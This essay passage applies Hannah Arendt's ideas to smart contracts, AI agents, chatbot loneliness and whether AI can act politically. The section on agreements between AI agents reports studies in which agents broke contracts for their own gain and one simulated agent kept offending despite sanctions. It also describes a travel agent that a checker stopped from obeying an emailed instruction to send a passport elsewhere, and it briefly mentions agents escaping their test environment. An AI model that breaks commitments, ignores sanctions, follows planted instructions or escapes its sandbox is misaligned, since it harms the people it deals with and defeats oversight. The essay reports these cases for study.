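Smart contracts are meant to enforce agreements without a sovereign or trust. The computer scientist Nick Szabo described them in 1997 as "a set of promises, specified in digital form" (quoted in Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). Most now run on a blockchain, which Levy (2017) describes as a database spread across many computers, so that no bank or other central authority has to keep the accounts.

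Suppose a farmer wants insurance against a dry June. She and an insurer write a short program that pays her 2,000 in digital currency if a certain weather station reports less than 20 millimeters of rain that month, and otherwise returns the money to the insurer. They put the program on a blockchain in a form neither can change. The insurer deposits the 2,000, which the program then controls, and the farmer pays a premium of 100. On July 1, a data service they both accepted sends in the rainfall figure. The computers in the network each run the program on that figure and record the same payment. The insurer can't refuse to pay, so the farmer doesn't need a lawyer to collect.

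This removes the first of Arendt's uncertainties, at least for the money in the deposit. By July the insurer may have new managers who regret the deal, but they cannot undo it. The second remains. If 40 millimeters of rain fall in one night and wash the crop away, the farmer gets nothing. *Uncertainty and dispute resolution for blockchain and smart contract institutions* observes that such contracts require enough certainty and foresight to be complete, meaning that the parties must have provided for every case. One contract about rain in June is still an island in Arendt's sense. A farmer whose water, loans and wages all depended on such programs would be closer to the secured path she warned about.

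The insurer's position is also odd if we think of it as a promise, because once he has made the deposit, he has nothing left to do and can neither keep his word nor break it.

### The DAO theft

In 2016 the users of Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, had to decide whether a program's result was final. That spring, thousands of people had put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. It had no managers, and investors were supposed to vote on what to fund. The program paid out withdrawals before it reduced the investor's balance. In June someone exploited this by requesting the money again during each payment, and took about $50 million worth of ether. SCL's *In Code we trust?* notes that these withdrawals were valid under the code's rules.

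The program made the attacker wait several weeks before moving the ether, and Ethereum's users spent that time arguing about what to do. Some said the investors had accepted the code and had to live with it, while others said nobody had agreed to be robbed. Developers then wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the ether to a place where investors could reclaim it. The people who ran the network's computers each had to decide whether to install it, and nobody could force them to. Most of them did, and the investors got their money back. A minority kept running the old version, in which the theft was never reversed, and their currency survives as Ethereum Classic.

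The code did turn out to depend on human agreement. A blockchain needs what Arendt called support, because its rules hold only while enough people keep running the same software. This applies to the minority as well as the majority, since even an unaltered blockchain needs people who agree to leave it alone. SCL concludes that smart contracts shift trust to coders and developers. That is partly right, because very few people could have written the new version, but the developers still needed thousands of others to adopt it.

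However, people with an ordinary grievance can't count on such a rescue. In November 2017 someone accidentally locked up more than 500,000 ether in another program, and Ethereum's users never agreed to release it. The farmer with the flooded field has no chance of persuading users around the world to change the network's software for her.

### Why enforcers might need to be ordinary people

Hobbes assumed that agreements need a central power to enforce them. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, point out that ancient Athens, medieval Iceland, and gold rush California before it had a state government all had law without a specialized enforcement agency. Their model shows how ordinary people could enforce the law themselves. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can cheat either of them. A buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for one period,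 and a boycott by one buyer is not enough to deter the seller.

Suppose, for illustration, that the seller gains 6 by cheating and loses 4 for each buyer who boycotts him. If he cheats Ana and only she boycotts, he comes out 2 ahead, but if Ben joins her, he ends up 2 behind. Ben loses 3 by boycotting and doesn't care about Ana, but he might still do it to keep the seller honest with him. If the seller's cheating would otherwise take an average of 1 from Ben each period, Ben recovers his loss once the boycott has deterred the seller for three periods.

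But Ana and Ben have different private ideas of what counts as cheating, so they need an institution that decides publicly. If it recognizes only half of what Ben considers cheating, he needs six periods to recover what he loses by boycotting. If it ignores his complaints, he won't help enforce the rules, and then the seller can cheat Ana too. The rules have to protect both of them, and they have to be public, clear and fairly stable, or Ben can't tell whether a boycott is due and whether Ana will join it. He also needs a chance to argue his side when a new kind of case comes up. Legal philosophers regard most of these features as marks of the rule of law, and Hadfield and Weingast derive them from enforcement's need for Ben's help.

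Hadfield and Weingast add in a footnote that the rules have to protect only the people whose help is essential. This has an uncomfortable implication for automation, which they do not discuss. Suppose the seller leaves a deposit of 10 with a program that pays it to any buyer he cheats. The program deters him without a boycott, which saves Ana and Ben money. But whoever writes its definition of cheating no longer needs either of them to enforce it, and so has less reason to listen to them. Hadfield and Weingast already doubt that the rule of law could survive if a state agency did all the enforcing. The same doubt seems to apply to a program that needs no help from citizens.

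Ana and Ben still have some protection if they can buy elsewhere, since a seller with unfair terms would lose customers. They have much less if the seller is the only supplier of water. Hadfield and Weingast say their seller could equally be a ruler and the buyers his citizens, who can't easily go elsewhere.

The model also differs from Arendt's picture because the buyers cannot talk to each other, and they use their leverage for separate, selfish reasons. Actual merchants and gold miners presumably talked a good deal. Still, each buyer who joins a boycott shows the other that she can count on him next time. If a program makes the boycott unnecessary, he loses that chance to show it.

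### Agreements between AI agents

Hobbes's problem reappears in recent work on AI agents. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of that summer play the customer or the supplier under eleven-week catering contracts. The agents were instructed to do as well as possible for themselves, and nothing forced them to keep the contract. When their partner kept its side as long as they kept theirs, they broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and the role. Among the customers, GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Making the contracts easier to fulfill did not make the agents more reliable.

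Agents breached contracts substantially less often when they were forbidden to break the contract first or told that they would deal with the partner again. Breach rates with these prompts were between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, though the agents also earned less. An agent's reliability in these games therefore depended heavily on its owner's instructions, which the other party usually can't see.

Punishment may not help much. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which 54 of 57 sanctions fell on one agent, Anchor, whose profile told it to create conflict. It carried on regardless. Among the agents that received sanctions, the median time to the next crime was one hour of game time. Hobbes's sword works because people fear it, but Anchor treated each report against it as more of the conflict it was meant to create. The paper concludes that courts and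 liability should apply to the organizations that run agents, which can still be made to pay.

Engineers can also prevent breaches instead of punishing them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) calls this "regimentation", as opposed to enforcement, which detects violations and then penalizes them. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, have built such a system. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better, and permits the passport to go only to the consulate. Before every action, the agency's agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects these terms, and a separate program checks the proof.

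The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but it can't prove that the hotel has the required rating, so the checking program blocks the booking. The agent then receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the program blocks that too. When the agent has booked every night and obtained the visa, the program releases the agency's fee of 300 euros without asking the family, so the family can't cheat the agency either. Ciliberto and colleagues write that the parties no longer need to trust the agent or each other, but concede that enforcement can't fix an agreement with the wrong terms.

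An experiment with older models suggests that an enforceable contract works best when the agents keep making voluntary deals alongside it. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a small board of colored squares where each needed the other to pay for some of its moves. In games that neither could finish alone, both finished 61 percent of the time with only non-binding deals, and 79 percent of the time with an enforceable contract that a judge model had turned into code. When the judge instead interpreted the original conversation at every move, both finished only 46 percent of the time.

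Neither contract covered all the squares the agents needed, so they still had to make voluntary deals. Agents whose contract stayed in ordinary language proposed about half as many of these deals as agents with the coded contract, and more often said that their contract made further deals unnecessary. When one agent could finish alone and the other couldn't, enforcing the contract in code also raised the weaker agent's score by 68 percent without significantly changing the stronger one's. These are software agents in a simple game, but people also sometimes stop cooperating beyond what their contract requires because they think it covers everything.

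### Room to keep faith

The best case for automated enforcement is that it lets people cooperate who otherwise wouldn't. Bushansky, in *Smart Contracts*, says it may be the "holy grail" of reliable transactions, because neither side can back out after the other has performed. The farmer can buy insurance from a foreign company she has never heard of, even if her country's courts are slow or corrupt. Few people would mind no longer having to trust a travel agency. People who cooperate through a program may also come to trust each other later.

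Levy objects that contracts do much more than secure performance. People leave terms vague on purpose, include terms they know no court would enforce, and often ignore a breach because they value the relationship. If a tenant falls ill and can't pay on the first of the month, a landlord with an ordinary lease can be lenient by doing nothing. If a program locks the door when the rent is late, he has to step in quickly, and can do so only if the program can be overridden. The parties could write in a ten-day grace period, but that would be another term of the lease. In Arendt's account, nobody can count on forgiveness in advance, and the landlord forgives for this tenant's sake.

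Forgiveness is still possible under automation, since a person can always give back money that a program has taken. But forgiving differs from undoing a transaction, because it leaves the deed as it was and lets people go on dealing with each other anyway. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses ["rollbacks"], tools that would void or undo what an agent has done. Ethereum's users reversed the DAO theft in a similar way, restoring the money without forgiving the thief.

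The tenants' strike shows more clearly how automation affects a group's power. Suppose the building has fifty tenants, and each can send her June rent to a program that holds it until July 1, or returns it at once if fewer than forty join. This solves Hobbes's problem, because nobody has to go first. A tenant who would never have relied on her neighbors' word may join, and a strike may happen that otherwise would not have.

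In the middle of June the landlord offers to replace the heating if he gets half the rent now. The program has no term for this, so the tenants have to turn him down even if they all want to accept. A rule letting a majority release the money would have been sensible, but to use it the tenants would have had to meet and persuade each other after all. In July the program returns the rent, and the landlord still hasn't fixed the heating. Because the money was locked up, no tenant learns what she would have learned from an ordinary strike, that her thirty-nine neighbors could have paid him and didn't.

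## Does reliance on AI isolate people and leave them politically powerless?

The tenants who put their rent into a program may lend each other tools and eat together on Sundays, yet not know which of their neighbors would hold out against the landlord. Arendt called people isolated if nobody will act with them, even if they have many friends, and she distinguished isolation from loneliness. Most research on how AI affects people's social lives measures loneliness or time spent with others, so it is only indirect evidence about their power.

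### Isolation, loneliness and solitude

The distinction comes from the last chapter of Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. She first published the chapter as an article, *Ideology and Terror* (1953). *Arendt's Theory of Totalitarianism* notes that it replaced the original concluding remarks in later editions of the book.

For Arendt, isolation is a political condition in which "there is nobody who will act with me". Loneliness concerns the whole of a person's life and means feeling deserted by all human companionship. A widower who chairs the allotment society may be lonely, but he has people to act with. A woman with a happy family and close friends is isolated, though not lonely, if none of them would ever go to a council meeting with her.

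Arendt also distinguished solitude from loneliness, a distinction she credited to the Greek philosopher Epictetus. A solitary man is alone but can keep himself company, while a lonely man can't make contact with the people around him. Arendt thought that all thinking takes place in solitude, as a conversation between "me and myself". The thinker includes other people in this conversation by imagining what they would say. But she also thought he needs real company afterwards, because only other people can confirm who he is. Without it, solitude can turn into loneliness.

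Arendt did not think isolation was always bad. A potter or a novelist has to withdraw from common affairs to make anything, but stays in touch with the world through the work. Isolation becomes unbearable, and turns into loneliness, when people can no longer add anything of their own to the world and are left only with the effort of staying alive.

Of the three conditions, only isolation makes people powerless in Arendt's account. She says that isolated people "are powerless by definition", so no study could refute the link, though researchers can study what isolates people and what happens to them afterwards.

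Arendt thought loneliness also does political damage by making people receptive to totalitarian ideologies, which deduce the whole of history from one premise, such as a struggle between races. People normally check their experience against other people's. A lonely person can't do this but can still reason logically, because two and two make four even in complete loneliness, and so may cling to a consistent argument wherever it leads. She quotes Martin Luther's remark that a lonely man "always deduces one thing from the other and thinks everything to the worst".

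If she is right, a chatbot that keeps a lonely man company might make him less receptive to such an ideology, provided it doesn't simply agree with his deductions. But it would not give him anyone to act with. It might also take up some of the time he would have spent in solitude, though a chatbot that raises good objections could help his thinking more than an hour alone.

### Why tyrants need isolated subjects

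Arendt took the political importance of isolation from Montesquieu, who argued that tyranny rests on it. She concluded in *The Human Condition* that tyranny was not simply one form of government among others, because any political organization requires people to act and speak together.

Suppose ten villagers would each refuse to pay a tax if the others refused too, but each suspects that one of the others reports to the governor. Nobody mentions the tax, so they never find out that all ten are willing to refuse. They can still marry, farm and play cards together. Ordinary tyranny leaves private life largely intact, which is why crafts can flourish under a benevolent tyrant.

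Totalitarian rule destroys private life as well. Arendt describes terror as an "iron band" that presses isolated people together until no space remains between them. People under such rule may rarely be physically alone, but they have lost both the ability to act and the privacy in which they could think.

In *On Violence*, Arendt argued that terror depends on isolation, which she called "atomization", though she found the word "outrageously pale". She wrote that terror can reach its full force only after every kind of organized opposition has disappeared.

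It is less clear whether isolation has to come first. In *Origins*, Arendt writes that isolation may be the beginning of terror, is certainly its most fertile ground and is always its result. Few people would dispute that terror isolates people. The claim that already isolated people are easier to recruit or terrorize is a historical one, and it matters more for AI, which might isolate people in countries where nobody is terrorizing them.

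### Clubs and the rise of the Nazi Party

In Arendt's own historical account, the breakdown of the class system after the First World War left behind what she called masses, people whom no party, trade union, town government or professional organization could integrate. In an earlier chapter of *Origins*, she writes that the Nazis and the Communists recruited most of their members from people who had never appeared on the political scene. The movements attracted "the completely unorganized", the typical "nonjoiners", earlier and more easily than the sociable members of the old parties. She thought the chief characteristic of such a person was "his isolation and lack of normal social relationships".

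If so, the Nazi Party should have grown more slowly in towns where many people belonged to clubs. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, found that it grew faster. They used surviving city directories from the 1920s to count 22,127 associations in 229 German towns, leaving out political and religious groups. Nearly half were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or animal breeders' societies. They then compared these counts with a sample of Nazi membership cards, which included 9,169 people from those towns who joined between 1925 and January 1933.

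People in towns with more clubs per inhabitant than the median joined the party at a rate 27 percent higher than people elsewhere. A one-standard-deviation increase in club density was associated with at least 15 percent faster recruitment. The pattern held for all types of clubs, whether they kept to one social group or brought different groups together.

Some other factor might have encouraged both club membership and Nazi recruitment. Catholics and industrial workers, for instance, were less inclined to join either clubs or the party, so the researchers adjusted for the numbers of both groups and for the size of each town. Most German states had restricted clubs until the revolution of 1848, and clubs that formed in that period tended to last. The researchers therefore used membership of gymnastics clubs in 1863 and attendance at a singers' festival in 1861 to predict how many clubs a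 town had in the 1920s. The Nazi Party also recruited faster in towns where these older records predicted more clubs, even though the nationalism of the 1860s had been mostly liberal.

This is fairly good evidence that clubs contributed to the party's growth. It is not conclusive, because the historical comparison covers only about 150 towns, and its result is no longer statistically significant when the researchers compare towns within the same state.

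The histories they cite show how it could have happened. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had been active in two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the Nazi Party in 1929 and recruited many members through his clubs. Among Nazis who joined in towns without a local branch, those with four or more connections to civic groups were 18 times as likely to found one as those with none. People who thought of the party as a gang of criminals changed their minds when they learned that a colleague they respected belonged to it.

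In Prussia, which had a fairly stable state government, the link between clubs and Nazi recruitment was "small and insignificant", according to UCLA Anderson Review, but in unstable states it was highly significant. Satyanath and colleagues conclude that people can use social ties for good or ill.

### What Arendt could reply

Arendt could point out that people can belong to a gymnastics club or a choir for twenty years without ever acting together on a public matter. She said the masses lacked organizations based on common interests, such as parties and unions, and the study did not count parties. She also held that people feel loneliness most sharply in the company of others, so club members could still be lonely.

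The reply saves part of her account. A choir member may well be isolated by her definition, but it is much harder to say that he lacks normal social relationships. And if club members count as lonely whenever they join a bad movement, no evidence could count against her account. Figures for whole towns don't show who joined the Nazi party, so she could also object that the recruits in a town full of clubs might have been the people who belonged to none. In Marburg, however, the historian Rudy Koshar found that new Nazi members belonged to more clubs on average than people who did not join the party.

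The political theorist Judith Shklar (1983) also criticized Arendt's theory of the masses. She called it the "least original and the most superficial" part of the book, as well as the most popular, and noted that Emil Lederer had already set out the classic version in *The State of the Masses*.

A better reply would give up Arendt's claim about recruits and keep the one about terror. The Nazis used people's trust in each other to build a movement, which had power in her sense, though such power need not be admirable. Once in government, they banned the other parties, abolished independent trade unions and brought most clubs under party control or closed them. This fits her claim in *On Violence* that organized opposition has to disappear before terror can reach its full force. Germans may have been isolated in 1938 largely because of what the regime had done since 1933.

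The study therefore weakens the case for the common fear that people who spend their evenings with chatbots instead of at clubs will be easy for a dictator to recruit. Club members in Weimar Germany were also easy to recruit, at least where the state was unstable. But the study does not weaken the case for fearing that people without the ties that clubs create would find it hard to resist a dictator already in power.

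### What Chinese censors remove

A government that shares Montesquieu's view of tyranny should worry more about whether its subjects are getting together than about what they think of it. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, found evidence of this priority. They built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them. Later they checked which posts had disappeared and compared them with those that remained in 85 topic areas.

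Censors were no more likely to remove posts that criticized the state, its leaders or its policies than other posts, even when the criticism was vitriolic. They concentrated on posts that reported, supported or might encourage joint activity, whatever the posts said about the government. After the police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei on April 3, 2011, people wrote many more posts about him and censorship rose sharply. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that King attributed this to the potential for protest. During another surge of posts, the level of censorship stayed about the same.

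The government may have been less tolerant of criticism than this suggests. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts coincided with official campaigns asking the public to criticize draft policies. Leaving up criticism it had requested doesn't show that the government would tolerate criticism from anyone at any time. After reanalyzing the data and studying censorship directives, Gueorguiev and Malesky argue for a more conservative version of the original claim.

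Even the conservative version gives Arendt's theory some support, because the censors seem to have been especially afraid of what she called power. It doesn't prove that they were right to be afraid, or that their censorship kept people isolated. The command view of power could also explain the finding, since any ruler would prefer complaints to riots.

The official consultations may be more relevant to AI than the censorship. A government can use criticism from individuals to find out which officials are corrupt or which policies will cause trouble. If AI helps everyone write to the authorities individually, even an authoritarian government might welcome the criticism, as long as the writers don't find each other.

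### Chatbots and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, reports one of the largest trials of how chatbots affect people's social lives. The researchers had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type or to speak with one of two ChatGPT voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

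Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, and they spent less time with other people. But they chose how long to use it, so this is only a correlation, and lonely people may have talked to it more. The kind of conversation was randomly assigned, so the trial can show its effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but also tended to leave them less dependent on the chatbot. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

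Other experiments have found that chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. This result is compatible with the first trial, because a chatbot that relieves loneliness for an hour may still be bad for people who use it instead of seeing their friends.

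In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though loneliness may again be the reason they turned to it. About 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person, so few of these young people can have replaced all their friends with AI.

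The figure of 93 percent is only partly reassuring in Arendt's terms, because a close friend is some protection against loneliness, but isolation depends on whether anyone would join in if, for example, a student wanted to oppose the closing of her school. Friends are the obvious people to ask, and the Nazi recruiters in Marburg knew how useful friends could be. But people can be close friends for years without asking this of each other.

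The opposite combination is also possible, since a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night might find the courage to go to a meeting. None of these findings shows that chatbots isolate people in Arendt's sense, and the trial was too short to show much about habits that take years to form.

### Contact among colleagues

Work is a better place to look for isolation, because colleagues have common concerns and some leverage over their employer. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. Some said they now first ask Claude, the company's AI assistant, questions they once took to colleagues. One reported asking more questions than before, most of them to Claude. Others said they worked with colleagues as much as ever. These are the impressions of people at the company that makes Claude, so they show that the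 change happens but not how common it is elsewhere.

Stronger evidence comes from open-source programmers, who write software that anyone may use. GitHub gave programmers free access to its AI coding assistant if they maintained sufficiently popular projects. Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), compared programmers just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups were otherwise similar, so the assistant probably caused the differences. Programmers with the assistant wrote more code, spent less of their effort managing projects, and did more of their work alone.

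Office workers seem to have changed less. Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), studied more than 6,000 employees, half of them randomly chosen to receive an AI tool. Those who used it spent two to three hours less on email each week, but about as much time in meetings as before. This may only mean that meetings change more slowly, since a worker can decide alone to let AI summarize her email but needs everyone's agreement to cancel a meeting. Less time on email also doesn't necessarily mean less contact, because she may be reading the same messages faster.

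Whether AI replaces human cooperation may depend more on what people want from one another than on how much help AI can give them. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen compared two kinds of online community in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (2024). After the release of ChatGPT, programmers asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site that discourages small talk. The researchers found no such decline in programming communities on Reddit, where people also go to chat. They suggest that social ties protected these communities.

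This suggests that AI is most likely to end contacts that people had only because they needed an answer. Such contacts are often shallow, and many Stack Overflow users were strangers who would never have acted together. But colleagues who stop asking each other questions may, like the chemist and the marketing manager, take longer to discover a shared grievance.

There is reasonable evidence that AI makes some people work alone more, but much less evidence that it leaves them with nobody who would act with them. To test the second claim, researchers would have to give AI to some workplaces and not others, then check a few years later whether people in the workplaces with AI were less likely to support one another in a dispute.

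### People who still organize

People who live with a lot of AI still organize, sometimes against the companies that make it. On November 3, 2026, American voters decided on local measures to restrict the construction of data centers, which house the computers that run AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about their utility bills, water use and air pollution.

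Arendt might not have been impressed by the votes themselves. She complained in a 1970 interview that the voting booth is too small because it has room for only one person. But a local measure usually reaches the ballot only after people have argued for it and organized support. People near a proposed data center can easily find each other, because they will share the same noise and water supply. They also have leverage, since a company can't build without land and usually needs permits.

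The votes are evidence against the claim that AI has already made Americans unable to act together. They are weaker evidence about how AI is affecting Americans now, because nobody knows how many people would have campaigned without it. Some campaigners may have used AI to read planning documents or write leaflets, in which case it helped them act in concert. Data centers may also be an unusually good cause for organizers. A data center next to a school angers a whole neighborhood at once, whereas people have no obvious place to gather when software replaces a few jobs in each of a hundred offices.

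Protests aimed directly at AI companies have been much smaller. In August 2026 a San Francisco court jailed Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, for refusing to leave a blockade of OpenAI's entrance. She had organized it with two other members of the group StopAI. Holdo (2026), in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, describes her as the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. Holdo, a political scientist who defends disruptive protest, thinks citizens may have a responsibility to do what Kaufmyn did. The district attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety to make their point.

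In her essay "Civil Disobedience", Arendt argued that people who break the law in protest matter politically only as members of a group, unlike a conscientious objector, who acts to keep his own conscience clear. By that standard, three organizers are enough to show that Kaufmyn was not isolated. But her group has little power unless many more people join it, and her sentence could discourage people from joining or prompt them to join.

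The campaigns against data centers have enough supporters, but Arendt would have wanted to know how long the campaigns last. A developer who loses a vote in November can come back two years later with a quieter design and an offer to pay for a new library. Opponents who got to know each other during the first campaign may need only a few phone calls to start again, while those who only voted the same way will each have to decide alone whether to do so.

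## Could AI systems themselves take part in political action?

Opponents of a data center might use an AI system to read the planning documents, but few would invite it to join the campaign. If AI systems could join campaigns or start their own, they would be participants in politics and not just a substitute for human cooperation. Arendt's account of action contains several reasons to think machines can't act. Some hold by definition, while others depend on how people currently build and use AI.

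### Who someone is

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt opens her chapter on action by comparing people with other things. Even identical bolts are separate objects, and she calls this bare difference "otherness". Living things also vary within a species. But only human beings can express how they differ from everyone else, and so communicate themselves as well as their hunger or fear.

Arendt compares speaking and acting to a second birth. People don't choose to be born, but they take on the fact of their birth when they start something on their own initiative. She cites Augustine, who wrote that man was created so that there would be a beginning. He used different Latin words for the beginning of the world and the beginning that came with man, which Arendt describes as "not the beginning of something but of somebody". Nobody can calculate what such a beginner will do. New things happen against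 overwhelming odds, as when life arose from lifeless matter, so they always look like miracles.

A deed also needs words. If a man stops his car across a road, he may have broken down, or he may be blocking trucks on their way to a building site. Onlookers find out which when he tells them what he is doing and what he means to do next. Without speech, Arendt writes, the deed would lose its subject, and "performing robots would achieve what, humanly speaking, would remain incomprehensible".

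By speaking and acting, a person also shows who he is. He can hide his talents and shortcomings, which are part of what he is, but he can't plan or control how he reveals who he is. Arendt compares this "who" to the daimon of Greek religion, a spirit that looks over a person's shoulder from behind, so that only the people he meets can see it. Anyone who tries to put this "who" into words ends up listing qualities that the person shares with others.

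The same problem arises when chatbots describe their users. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) discusses people who asked ChatGPT to describe them based on their past conversations. One thought his portrait "sounded like me without being about me". When users compared their portraits online, one joked that they might all be the same person. Longo and Kudina nevertheless think that people show who they are when they correct such portraits and laugh about them in public.

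Arendt adds that people reveal who they are only when they are with others, "neither for nor against them". She excludes criminals, who are against everybody and have to hide, and people who do good works, who are for everybody and have to remain anonymous. An AI assistant resembles the second group, since its makers train it to be for its users and its name does not appear on the letters it writes for them to sign. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* (2025) lists individualism among the assumptions behind "human-centered" AI and draws on Arendt's view of human existence as essentially political. By Arendt's standard, even a very helpful assistant is for one person and is not with others in the way a neighbor at a meeting is.

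Arendt's sentence describes silent robots, so it doesn't strictly apply to machines that can explain themselves. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic published a new bound related to the Riemann zeta function, with an appendix in which Claude explains how it arrived at the result. But for Arendt, speech makes a deed belong to someone, and an explanation can be clear and correct without settling whether there is anyone behind it.

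### Computers and reckoning

Arendt had discussed computers a few pages earlier. She distinguished thinking, which has no aim outside itself, from cognition, which pursues a definite result and stops when it gets there. She separated both from logical reasoning, such as deducing conclusions from axioms, which she called a sort of "brain power" comparable to the body's labor power. She said that intelligence tests measure this power much as other devices measure strength.

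Arendt argued that if human beings were merely animals with superior brain power, the new electronic machines would be homunculi, or little artificial men, because they were already far more "intelligent" than people. She concluded that Hobbes was wrong to consider "reckoning with consequences" the highest human capacity. She called computers "mere substitutes and artificial improvers of human labor power".

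Arendt's argument does not require machines to be bad at anything. A model could pass every test of intelligence, and she could reply that the tests measure brain power, which can't build a common world. Progress in AI therefore can't refute her view, but the failures of earlier machines were never evidence for it either. Current models also do much of what she called cognition. It is harder to say whether they think in her sense, because she held that thinking produces no results that anyone could check.

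### Does an actor have to be born?

If an actor must literally have been born, no AI system can act. But that settles the question by definition, without explaining why birth was so important to Arendt. In a passage that Levine quotes, she describes human existence as "a free gift from nowhere". The "future man" whom scientists promised to produce seemed to her to want to exchange this gift for something he had made himself. Yet a child conceived in a laboratory is surely as much a beginner as any other. She seems to count as one because she arrives in a world that existed before her and because nobody has decided who she will be.

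An AI model also arrives in an existing world, but its developers have usually decided what character they want it to have and trained it accordingly. Parents try to shape a child's character too, with much less control. The difference is partly one of degree, since the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment show that developers' control is incomplete. But a product that doesn't work as intended isn't necessarily somebody new. We don't say that a car with faulty steering took the initiative when it went somewhere nobody planned.

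### Copies of one model

Today's systems have the most trouble with the condition that an actor must be unique among equals. Suppose a town has an AI system speak at its council meetings, and a developer uses another copy of the same model. The town's copy attacks the developer's plans and the developer's copy defends them. A lawyer could also have argued for either side, but she has a life outside the case and might live next to the building site. The model has no view of its own apart from the side it is given. Ohly writes that a language model with a different profile for each user differs only from itself. Its copies have what Arendt called otherness, like the two bolts, but it is less clear that they have uniqueness.

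Arendt thought that every life between birth and death can be told as a story. The person who lives it is its hero but not its author, since other people's actions help determine how it turns out. Identical twins start out with nearly the same genes but become different people because they lead different lives. A copy of a model may start from the same state every morning and keep nothing from the day before. Even if it kept its memories, its owner could duplicate it, creating two heroes with the same past, or restore an earlier version and erase the memories it had formed since.

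Most of this is true of AI systems today but not true by definition. A company could run one system for twenty years under one name, with its own memory, and never copy it. The system would then have something like a life story. Companies have little reason to do this, because copying is a large part of what makes AI cheap.

Equality is another problem. Arendt thought that political institutions make people equal, so they could in principle make machines equal too. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that membership in a political community depends partly on who does the recognizing, so the question is more about humans than about AI. But if each copy of an AI system had a vote, the side with the most computers would win. If all the copies shared one vote, they would first have to agree, even though a copy working for a town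 and one working for a developer have been told to disagree.

### Initiative and exposure

AI systems usually begin a task because someone has asked them to. In July 2026 Levent Alpoge, a Harvard mathematician who also works for Anthropic, announced that the model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem almost ninety years old. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes him thanking a friend, Akhil, "for asking about it". In Arendt's terms, Akhil seems to have taken the initiative by asking, even though Fable did the work.

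This could change too, since engineers can build agents that look for their own projects. *Natality and Plurality in Hannah Arendt* links plurality to continuing dialogue within institutions, and natality to the disruptions that challenge them. An AI system might be able to take part in that dialogue long before it could start such a disruption. For example, it could answer objections on a town planning committee for years without ever proposing something nobody had thought of.

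*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) raises another doubt by pointing out that philosophers usually explain actions by the agent's beliefs, desires and reasons, and that AI agents are not known to have such mental states. Arendt relies less on inner states, because she thinks other people can see who someone is even when that person cannot. A complete scan of a model's workings would not settle for her whether it can act. She would want to know what happens when the model is among others who can respond to it.

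The actor also has to be willing to take a risk. Anthropic's post on the new bound credits Claude with the "courage" to treat a whole mathematical space at once instead of taking a more cautious route. For Arendt, being willing to act and speak at all already takes courage, because people can't take back what others have seen of them. A model risks very little if its approach fails, since its user can open a new session. An AI system with a lasting public name would have something to lose if it cared about its reputation.

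### Can AI occupy politics without acting in it?

Ohly argues that AI can't act politically but could still take over the space where people do. He first questions Arendt's claim that action goes on directly between people, without things as intermediaries, since speech needs sound waves and a secret vote needs ballots. If everything material were outside politics, a parliament could not act when it decides how to spend taxes.

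He resolves this by treating action and production as different categories that can apply to the same situation. Someone who pays at a self-service checkout completes the same transaction as someone who pays a cashier, but the cashier and her customer also recognize each other as free persons. Similarly, members of parliament act when they argue over who should pay more tax, but filling in tax forms is not action.

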